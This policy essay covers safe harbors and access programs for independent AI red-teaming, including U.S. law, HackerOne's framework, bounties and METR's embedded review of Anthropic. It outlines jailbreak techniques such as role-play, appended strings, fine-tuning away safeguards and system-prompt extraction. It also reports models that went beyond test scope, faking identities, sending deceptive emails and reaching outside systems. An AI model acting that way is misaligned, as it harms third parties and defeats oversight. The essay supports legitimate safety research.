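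Skeptics can point to the many published jailbreaks. In their 2024 memo, Klyman and colleagues replied that much of this research came from groups with direct connections to the companies they tested, and that thousands of less connected researchers might be unwilling to take the risk. This is plausible, but they gave no figures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quoted the memo's opening claim that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening bans. This lends the claim some authority but adds no new evidence.

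Longpre and colleagues also argued that the promises would not help attackers, because anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose the protection. This is convincing for the legal safe harbor, since a scammer who already risks prison is unlikely to care whether OpenAI has promised not to sue researchers.

The argument is less convincing for the technical safe harbor, because an attacker who passes as a researcher may keep an account that the company would otherwise have closed. Suppose 990 researchers and ten attackers register, and without the safe harbor the company would suspend 60% of the researchers and 90% of the attackers. If the safe harbor keeps all of those accounts open, it protects 594 researchers and nine attackers, or 66 researchers for each attacker. It is then worthwhile if an attacker who keeps an account does less than 66 times as much harm as a protected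 researcher does good.

The benefits of a safe harbor almost certainly outweigh the risks for research on insulting language, but may well not for research on viruses that could start a pandemic. This also depends on how quickly the company can spot an attacker posing as a researcher, and on whether the attacker could get the same help from an open model. Klyman and colleagues went too far when they wrote that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". Longpre and colleagues were more careful. They believed the benefits would outweigh the risks, but called for more empirical study of the trade-off.

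### Objections and replies

Companies may worry that attackers will claim to be researchers. Under the proposal, an attacker would also need a recognized institution, a plan registered in advance and a supervisor who would confirm it. This would stop most casual impostors, but someone could still steal a student's login or misuse a real university position, so companies would have to keep monitoring registered accounts and researchers would have to accept being monitored.

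A related objection is that companies can't judge intent. Registration partly avoids this problem because the company can check whether Maya did what she said she would do without judging why she did it. The company still can't see what she does with the answers. Her university can supervise her more closely, but a committee used to reviewing interviews and surveys may know little about malware or toxins. The committee would need outside experts, and the proposal doesn't specify who would pay them.

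Some answers are dangerous no matter who asks. If a model gives Maya working instructions for a chemical weapon, a thief could copy them from her laptop even if she behaves perfectly. The confidentiality rule reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect tests for every output that usage policies forbade, including such instructions, as long as the test was legal. For the most dangerous subjects, vetted access with strict security is probably better. A researcher can also often demonstrate a flaw without keeping the full answer. Barton-Cooper, for instance, removed the dangerous details from the evidence when he reported a chemical-weapons jailbreak.

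Vouching also favors people with good connections. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that their plan would have "severe limitations" if companies chose only a few partners or left out their critics. They suggested that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program that gives researchers computing power, help select the partners. They also wanted the partners to include nonprofits such as EleutherAI and universities outside the United States. This would help students at less famous universities, but not people with no institution. Reid Southen, the concept artist whom Midjourney banned, is the only co-author listed without an institution, so he might not have qualified for an exemption unless an organization sponsored him.

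Companies had reason to refuse a safe harbor, because they would give up some control over their services and receive reports that might embarrass them. According to Klyman and colleagues' memo, some companies supported the idea, but several had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government forced them to. By February 2025, Klyman and colleagues were recommending that policymakers mandate safe harbors if companies did not adopt them voluntarily.

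Others have since endorsed the design. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends protecting researchers from both lawsuits and suspensions if they can show they followed the rules. It adds that companies could make these commitments by contract without waiting for a law. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) found in November that independent evaluation still relied on the goodwill of a few companies.

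### The 2025 follow-up

A safe harbor protects Maya while she looks for a flaw, but it doesn't ensure that anyone fixes what she finds. In March 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors addressed this in a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. In their summary of it, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) wrote that many researchers never reported the flaws they found, or told only one developer about a flaw that affected several.

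The paper proposes a standard flaw report, which would be much more useful to an engineer than a screenshot of one bad answer. It lists the system, the time of the test, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and the policy that the output violates. It should also state how often the flaw appears. If the chatbot answered 31 of Maya's 100 Zulu prompts and two of her English ones, she would report both numbers. With only 100 prompts, the true rate for similar Zulu prompts could plausibly be from 22% to 40%, but the gap between the languages is too large to be chance.

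Maya would send the report to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to every company likely to have the same flaw, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. The center would also decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw secret and handle requests for more time. The 2024 paper's usual 90-day limit may be enough for one company to fix its own software, but not for several companies to fix a flaw they share.

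The follow-up kept the call for protection, which covers both lawsuits and "punitive account bans", according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). Longpre and Appel's wording of the legal promise favors the researcher slightly more. They said companies should commit not to take legal action if there is "no evidence" that the researcher broke their rules, so Maya would not have to prove her good intentions first. They also wanted companies to accept anonymous reports and to pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws.

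Standard reports could also improve the technical safe harbor. If the company suspends Maya, the reviewer can check whether she has reported flaws before and whether her prompts match those reports. An attacker could file a few reports as cover, but would have to reveal working jailbreaks. This check would help Maya less in her first weeks, before she has found anything to report.

The group then built a reporting tool. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues examined 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three let people report anonymously. The systems also asked for different information, and the number of required answers ranged from four on one of OpenAI's forms to as many as 20 on a US government form. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimated that reporting a flaw separately to a dozen organizations could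 take a day or more. With the new tool, a researcher fills out one report and chooses who should receive it. When the group released the tool in July, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations.

Even a report sent through the proper channel can go unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent his chemical-weapons jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. By August 2026 he had received only an automated reply.

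## Legal and company protections for good-faith research

If Maya, the student in the earlier example, jailbreaks a chatbot, a prosecutor could charge her with a crime, and the company could sue her or close her account. In the United States, government policy reduces the risk of prosecution and part of the risk of a lawsuit, but it leaves companies free to close accounts.

The main American protections are a Justice Department policy, an exemption from copyright law and the Copyright Office's findings about AI testing. Companies can also adopt a standard promise written by HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other organizations.

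| Protection | Criminal charges | Lawsuits | Loss of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy (2022) | Rules out federal computer fraud charges for good-faith security research | No effect | No effect |
| Copyright exemption for security research | Only under Section 1201 | Only under Section 1201 | No effect |
| Copyright Office findings on AI testing (2024) | Weaken a case under Section 1201 | Weaken a case under Section 1201 | No effect |
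| HackerOne's AI safe harbor (2026) | Makes the access authorized, but can't bind prosecutors | Rules out suits by the company that adopts it | Waives some terms of service |

### When federal prosecutors hold back

*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* sets out when U.S. federal prosecutors should not charge researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law against unauthorized access. To qualify, the work must be solely for testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability". Researchers must also try to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner is not acting in good faith, even if they call it research.

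The definition fits some AI research better than the rest. A chatbot that reveals another customer's conversation clearly has a security flaw. It is less clear that a chatbot has one if it gives worse financial advice to people of one race, or if it answers Maya's questions about self-harm in Zulu.

Under another part of the policy, which may help Maya more, breaking an access rule in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify federal charges. This applies whether or not her work counts as security research, so a jailbreak from her own account is unlikely to lead to prosecution just because the company's terms forbid it. She would have less protection if she came back after a ban, as Reid Southen did at Midjourney. The department still pursues people who are "not authorized at all" to access a computer, and a company could argue that this describes a banned user.

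Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any charge under the statute. If the specialists advise against it, the prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes get approval. This policy is a real check, but the department could replace it without any new law, as it did with the 2014 version.

Companies can also sue under the same statute. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* notes that the policy doesn't affect those suits, and that it was unclear how much it would change prosecutors' behavior. When the department announced the policy, it said it had never been interested in prosecuting good-faith research.

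### The petition for a copyright exemption

Every three years the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions to Section 1201, the ban on getting around technical protections on copyrighted works such as software. One exemption covers good-faith security research, but only on a lawfully acquired device or with permission from the system's owner or operator. ChatGPT and Claude run on their companies' servers, so a researcher who tests them without permission would struggle to qualify.

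In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Supporters wanted it to cover other harmful output too. They included HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (an advocacy group) and a group of academics, among them Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre, who had proposed the safe harbor that spring. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research.

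The opponents mostly objected that the request was too broad. An association of app developers said it could damage "all software markets". The organizations behind DVD and Blu-ray copy protection feared that it would cover any disc player with an AI feature. A coalition called Joint Creators argued that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of use. Its representative said at the hearing that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability".

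The U.S. Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024, largely because an exemption has to remove an obstacle that Section 1201 creates, and the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' control over their own services. In the *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, accepted that the research was valuable and probably a lawful use of any copyrighted material.

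If the exemption had passed, a company could not have won a Section 1201 case against Maya for covered research, but it could still have closed her account. The Register quoted Longpre and colleagues' paper on this point: "Legal safe harbors still do not prevent account suspensions". They had written that sentence to argue for a technical safe harbor, but the Register used it as evidence against the legal protection they were asking for.

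IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Copyright Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said the refusal was not a judgment on the research itself. "It simply is not within the scope of 1201," she said. The Register suggested that Congress might want to act.

### Why a jailbreak is probably not circumvention

The Register also concluded that ordinary red teaming probably doesn't violate Section 1201. A violation requires bypassing a measure that "effectively controls access" to a work, meaning that people normally need some information or process, such as a password, to get in. The researchers had described three measures that might qualify.

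The first was the account. A login system controls access, and breaking into one could violate the law. But a suspended researcher who opens a new account with a different card and phone number logs in with a valid password, and most federal trial courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission. The Register added that this was "not an approval of this conduct".

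Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, were an easier case. A program can deal with them by waiting longer after each error. The Register described this as closer to obeying the limit than evading it, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it. Researchers can also switch between internet addresses. The Register said this probably fell outside the law too, but based that view on little evidence.

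The Register reasoned that guardrails such as filters, system prompts and safety training do not work like a lock, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts can get past them without a key. A user who is refused an answer about malware might get one by putting the same question inside a role-play. The system processes both prompts in the same way.

Some jailbreaks append a string of seemingly random text to a request. The Register considered these the closest to traditional circumvention, but doubted that they bypass the model's training any more than a cleverly worded request does. Researchers can also weaken a model's safety training by training it further on their own data. The Register doubted that this would count as circumvention either, partly because customers sometimes weaken the safety training by accident when they use harmless data.

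The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but not about all jailbreaks. The NTIA would call it circumvention if a researcher jailbroke a model to read a system prompt that the company had trained the model to keep secret. On that view, researchers who extract hidden text take more legal risk than those who test for harmful answers. The people who tried to extract o1's hidden reasoning might face a similar argument, although the NTIA's example concerned only system prompts.

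The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* gives a favorable but fairly cautious reading of the decision. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote it, had argued for the exemption at the hearing. The article suggests that researchers threatened under Section 1201 for using these common techniques may now have legal grounds to call the threat bogus. It also warns that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security is probably still illegal, and that the computer fraud statute remains a risk. The Register used hedged terms such as "unlikely" and drew conclusions from the evidence submitted, so a court with different facts could disagree.

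### The evidence of deterrence

The researchers had to show that Section 1201 was hindering their work, and the Register found no specific example of a project abandoned because of it. But one study they submitted shows what effect the threat of suspension can have.

In *Masterkey*, a study of automated jailbreaking, Gelei Deng and colleagues left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main experiment. They did so because Ernie worked best in Chinese and because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks, which made extensive trials infeasible. They ran a smaller test on Ernie instead, and limited that too because of the risk of suspension. This is stronger evidence than the informal discussions that Longpre and colleagues relied on, because the researchers recorded what they had cut and why.

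The same team reported no such trouble when it tested two OpenAI models, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Bard. The Register listed several other studies that had jailbroken commercial models without apparent difficulty. The threat was real at Baidu, but these published papers suggest that it varied a good deal between companies. There are only a few of them, and they leave out anyone who gave up.

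The Register found Southen's case less persuasive. His bans were some evidence that account controls hamper research, but his article with Gary Marcus did not show that opening new accounts had taken him much time or money. The Register also found no support for the claim by Longpre and colleagues that lost subscriptions could quickly add up to hundreds of dollars, and no sign that Midjourney had ever threatened Southen under Section 1201.

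The NTIA accepted researchers' general statements that the law discouraged them. It argued that Section 1201 could add to the fear of an account ban, because the law's penalties may be heavier than those for breaking a user agreement. That is a fair point about how people weigh risks, but the Register was deciding whether this exemption would help, so it was reasonable to ask for at least one project that the law, rather than the account rules, had stopped.

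The NTIA also wanted to drop the requirement for lawful access or the owner's permission. The Register had significant reservations about this because the research would take place on someone else's servers. Generating answers costs money, and heavy unauthorized use could affect a company's ability to offer free or cheap services. A company can make the same argument for suspending a tester who sends hundreds of thousands of prompts, even if it doesn't doubt the tester's motives.

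### The current round

The next set of exemptions will take effect in October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the existing one for security research, and *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research law, counted four petitions to renew it. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so security researchers can expect to keep theirs until October 2030.

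That renewal would not settle the legal position of AI research. In 2024 the NTIA asked the Register to read "security flaw or vulnerability" broadly enough to include biased or infringing output. The Register declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand the existing exemption, and partly because the condition about lawful access or permission would still have excluded most of the people who wanted help.

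The office has sorted the new requests into ten classes, but it's unclear from its summary of the proceeding whether any of them covers AI research. If one does, its supporters have until December 7, 2026, to submit evidence. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, to respond, and final replies are due by March 22.

To do better than in 2024, supporters would need a researcher who could describe a specific project and the access control that blocked it, and explain why Section 1201 was the deciding factor. An attempt to read a secret system prompt might be the most promising case, since the NTIA already thinks the law applies to it. A researcher who had only lost an account would probably fail for the same reason supporters did in 2024.

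### What companies authorize

The law doesn't stop companies from suspending researchers' accounts, so protection against suspension has to come largely from the companies. Their published rules tend to cover software flaws more clearly than harmful answers. OpenAI, for example, invites people acting in good faith to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" and offers rewards through its bug bounty. That description plainly covers someone who finds a way into other customers' accounts, but it may not cover Maya, who found that a chatbot answers questions in Zulu that it should refuse.

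OpenAI extended its protection to academic safety research in 2024, but it now bans unsolicited safety testing, so researchers appear to need permission first, as they do at Anthropic. In a February 2025 review of the field, Klyman and colleagues wrote that researchers were not allowed to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to American national security.

HackerOne (2026) tried to close this gap in January with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. The company also grants "limited exemptions" from restrictive terms of service and supports the researcher if someone else makes a claim over authorized work. According to CyberScoop, the framework covers AI safety and unintended behavior and output, so it should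 apply to tests like Maya's.

The announcement doesn't mention suspensions. A company that waives its rule against jailbreaking gives up the most obvious reason for closing Maya's account, but its classifier could still flag her before anyone noticed the waiver. She would then have a good argument for an appeal, but the technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues drafted would have protected her account more directly.

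The researcher and the company may also disagree about what counts as good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide to its older promise for security research, refers both sides to common best practices and advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. Those practices are a workable standard in computer security, where people have argued about them for decades. AI red teamers have less to refer to, since they still disagree about matters as basic as whether to publish the prompts they used.

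HackerOne's announcement names no company that has adopted the AI framework. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but adoption is optional for customers. Until a major AI developer publicly adopts the framework, it offers little to people who test that developer's models.

The promise also applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose a bank builds a customer service chatbot on Claude and adopts the safe harbor. Maya can test the chatbot without fear that the bank will sue her, but the bank can't waive Anthropic's rules. If her jailbreaks trigger Anthropic's classifiers, Anthropic may act against the bank's account, and the bank may regret inviting her. HackerOne had raised the reverse problem with the Copyright Office in 2024, in which a model's developer might welcome testing while the businesses that run copies of the model do not.

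The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields organizations from liability when they share information for cybersecurity purposes, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy found no equally clear protection for sharing flaws unrelated to security. This could matter for the disclosure center that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025, which would pass one report to every affected developer. In September, *Policy Pulse* reported that Congress had extended the 2015 law's protection only until December 11.

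### Proposals for new laws

Some European governments are considering statutory protection that a justice ministry could not withdraw on its own. Latvia's Ministry of Defence held a public consultation until August 28 on adding a safe harbor for researchers to the country's cybersecurity law, according to an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026).

The British proposal is more tentative. Members of the House of Lords from several parties put forward an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would give the government 12 months to report on whether good-faith security researchers need a legal defense under the Computer Misuse Act. Such a defense would help researchers who ended up in court, but the amendment would not create one. By September 3 the committee had not reached the amendment and had one sitting left. Both proposals concern security research, so they would raise the same question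 as the American policy about whether a harmful answer is a security flaw.

In the United States, this year's proposals deal more with government testing than with independent researchers. An executive order of June 2 directed three agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in September that Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace this scheme with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties.

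The case for compulsion grew stronger over the summer. After Anthropic's models escaped from test environments in July and gained access to three organizations' systems, the company paused both its own and outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. It has since required outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to work without internet access by default. The pause was sensible, but it meant the company alone decided when outsiders could test its models, at a time when there was unusually good reason to want an independent opinion. Under Warner's bill, the government would no longer need the company's consent.

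A compulsory review would still do nothing for Maya's account. The National Security Agency would presumably focus on hacking and other threats to national security, and it might keep its results secret. It is unlikely to check whether a chatbot gives self-harm instructions in Zulu.

Other bills could make independent testing harder. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator is in place. *Policy Pulse* warned that laws built around definitions of dangerous capabilities have often covered the tools researchers use to find and demonstrate flaws. If this bill's definitions are loosely written, they could cover a red teamer's collection of working jailbreaks.

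## Programs that give outside researchers access to AI models

Researchers who don't want to rely on legal protection can ask a company for access instead. OpenAI and Anthropic give some outsiders free use of their models and pay others to attack the safeguards. The programs that offer the deepest access are also the smallest. A few evaluators get versions of the models with the safeguards removed, and Anthropic has let some study its internal records.

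### Credits without protection

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program provides up to $1,000 in API credits, which expire after 12 months and work only on public models. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be nonprofits that do research or people actively affiliated with a university or other research organization. They must also be in a country where OpenAI offers its API. Maya would qualify, but someone without an institution, like Reid Southen, probably wouldn't.

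For a simple test, at an invented price of 2 cents per exchange, the grant would pay for 50,000 exchanges, and Maya needs only 200. But if each run of a test has the model work by itself for an hour and costs $5, the grant pays for 200 runs. The earlier example of a hidden limit also had 200 tasks, and most evaluators would have attributed the drop in its score to chance.

OpenAI reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants can expect their credits about four to six weeks after the review ends. Someone who applied on April 1 might wait until August. OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 within a few months this year, so a researcher's credits for studying a model could easily arrive after its successor had come out.

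The program also offers no protection from suspension. OpenAI invites proposals on how people could misuse its models and what kinds of red teaming might help developers. But researchers who receive credits must still follow its usage policies, which forbid unsolicited safety testing and circumventing safeguards. In the FAQ, OpenAI tells researchers who think their work got them banned to submit an appeal. Approving a proposal might count as soliciting the tests, but OpenAI doesn't promise this in the FAQ or the program description. The credits are tied to one account and can't be transferred, so a suspended researcher would presumably lose the rest of the grant too.

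Anthropic has offered free credits for safety and alignment research through its External Researcher Access Program. It restricted the credits to public models, explaining that the program handles too many people to include experimental models. Google had no researcher access program for Gemini when Longpre and colleagues compared companies in 2024.

Anthropic has been more generous to scientists who use AI for other research. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* reported credits of up to $20,000 a month, which is 20 times OpenAI's maximum for a whole year. Applicants had to pass a biosecurity review. OpenAI has a separate program for scientists, but according to its *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years, so Maya couldn't apply. Some scientific projects may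 need more computing than safety tests do, but companies also have a commercial reason to favor them, because discoveries, unlike jailbreaks, advertise the model.

Anthropic pays and mentors its fellows for four months and accepts people without previous experience. It says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from the fellowship. The fellows mostly use open-source models and public APIs, so they get little special access to Claude. They also work on questions that Anthropic considers priorities, so someone who wanted to investigate its account bans would probably need another sponsor.

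### What researchers can study without the company

Many safety questions don't require a commercial model. Researchers can download an open-weight model, examine its internal activity, retrain it and compare its behavior before and after. Other questions depend on things that only a company can provide:

| Question | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| What happens inside a model when it refuses a request? | An open-weight model |
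| Does further training on harmless data weaken a model's safety training? | An open-weight model |
| Does a particular chatbot refuse less often in Zulu than in English? | The deployed product |
| How often do a company's classifiers block legitimate virologists? | The deployed product |
| What could a new model do for an attacker who got past its safeguards? | A version without safeguards |
| Is AI speeding up the company's own research? | Internal data |

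Some research requires access to the deployed product. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so a researcher with a copy of the underlying model couldn't learn from it how often Fable's biology classifier makes mistakes, or whether a frequently flagged account gets stricter filters. Likewise, Maya could try her prompts on an open model to see which languages look promising, but she wouldn't learn what a Zulu speaker gets from ChatGPT.

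### Paying people to break the safeguards

Companies also pay people to attack their models. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) says it hires workers through data platforms for jobs that include adversarial testing and uses outside experts as red teamers. These testers have permission because the company gave them the task.

In a bug bounty, the company pays only the testers who break its safeguards. Anthropic lists a bounty, classifiers and a rapid response to new jailbreaks among its protections against people who want help with known chemical or biological weapons. When a tester reports a prompt that gets past a classifier, the company can confirm that it works, train the classifier on similar prompts and let testers try again. Circa's bookmakers similarly take an expert's bet and then correct the odds.

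A bounty appeals most to expert jailbreakers, the people an ordinary classifier would flag most often. Suppose a company offers $20,000 for a jailbreak, and searching for one takes 80 hours. A beginner with a 2% chance of success would earn an average of $5 an hour, while an expert with a 40% chance would earn $100.

If nobody claims a jailbreak bounty, the safeguards may be strong, or too few people may have tried. Suppose each tester has an independent 3% chance of finding a jailbreak. Ten testers would all fail about 74% of the time (0.97^10), so their failure would be very weak evidence that the safeguards are strong. A hundred testers would all fail only about 5% of the time. A company that cites an unclaimed bounty as evidence of safety should therefore publish how many people took part and how long they spent.

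An invitation to a bounty presumably counts as the authorization Anthropic requires for jailbreaking, but only for the systems and harms the bounty covers. In a bounty on weapons, a tester who moved on to ransomware would again be subject to the ordinary rules, and Maya's finding about self-harm in Zulu would earn nothing. The company therefore influences which flaws people look for when it chooses which ones it pays for.

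### Models without their safeguards

Before a release, a company may let outside evaluators test a version of a model that the public will never get. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 itself, but it also gave outside evaluators versions of the model with and without harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic considered the results when it decided whether to launch.

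Evaluators learn more if they can test a model both with and without harmlessness training. Suppose a model completes 2% of a set of hacking tasks with the training and 60% without it. Someone who had only the first version might conclude that the model was bad at hacking, when it was mostly refusing. Comparing the scores shows how much hacking the refusals prevent, and so how much an attacker would gain from a jailbreak.

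Testing a model without safeguards can also harm people outside the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off their cybersecurity classifiers. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reported that the models took 19 actions to try to compromise real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network but went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

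The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and had not told the models to stay offline. It has since started building tighter network controls and live monitoring. The incident supports limiting such versions to laboratories that can contain them. But choosing testers well was not enough, since the institute was already a carefully chosen, expert tester.

Anthropic also planned a vetted-access program for biologists. It judged that Mythos 5 couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to create a new biological weapon, but found this much harder to judge than with earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up an expert team's work. It therefore restricted advanced biology in Fable 5 and planned to offer Mythos 5's full biology abilities to approved users with a specific beneficial purpose.

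OpenAI also offers free API use of its GPT-Rosalind model for defensive biology, such as disease surveillance, epidemic modeling and developing medical countermeasures, according to its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. Like the vetted cybersecurity programs, these schemes are mainly for people who want to use a model, such as a scientist developing a vaccine, rather than people who want to test its safeguards, such as a scientist measuring how far it would help a poisoner.

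### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that tested Mythos 5 before its launch, has had the deepest access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, but that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

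METR published two major pieces of work on Anthropic that autumn, on very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out in October, and METR had agreed to it before the new arrangement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) followed in November.

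| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The risk that misaligned models cause a catastrophe | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| Evidence METR used | Anthropic's internal risk report from August | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto the review or redact it | Could redact information that wasn't public |
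| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, but readers still can't see those examples to judge the monitoring for themselves.

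The November assessment went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup.

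Readers can check only part of METR's evidence. METR published an analysis estimating that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices in the analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The benchmarks alone therefore don't show whether progress sped up a little or a lot. METR also relied on estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, forecasts and other internal measures, but Anthropic had it remove all of these. METR could say where a redaction mattered, so readers know where they have to trust it.

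METR depended on Anthropic for its evidence too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so outsiders don't know what the check would have found.

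Even so, the access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements about the speedup from AI, which nobody with an ordinary account could have found. In August Anthropic told the public that the speedup was significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the overall speedup was more than twofold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

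Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers speed up. The same concern led it to hide its limit on AI research in Fable 5. Brinsa writes that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were also commercially sensitive. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. That would let someone other than METR check the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors, provided Congress kept it secret.

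### Whether a company can choose its critics

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank can't remove its supervisors for writing something unwelcome. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw.

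METR has taken some precautions against conflicts of interest. It relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepts free use of models from the companies it studies. It also disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

These measures deal with money and jobs, but METR also depends on the companies for future access. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that its need for good relations had affected which redactions it contested and how it handled some unflattering claims. METR had an incentive not to disclose this, so the admission is better evidence of the problem than Gyges's account of METR's social life.

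But METR has criticized Anthropic repeatedly. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, in which it found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. It then wrote an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report. In October, Anthropic could have vetoed a critical review but allowed METR to publish it, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions when Anthropic checked the review before publication. An evaluator that served Anthropic's interests would probably have been less critical. The record doesn't show what METR would do if a finding seriously threatened a product launch, which is when its independence would matter most.

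The best reply to Gyges is that an evaluator holding a company's training methods is an attractive target for thieves and has to protect that information. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. A lone researcher could hardly match those precautions.

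This justifies strict conditions for access, but a government agency or another independent body could decide who meets them instead of the company. It could approve evaluators for their security and expertise, then assign one to each company. The company could still ask for redactions, and someone outside it could settle disputes about them. Longpre and colleagues made a similar proposal for ordinary accounts, in which universities and other independent bodies would help select researchers.

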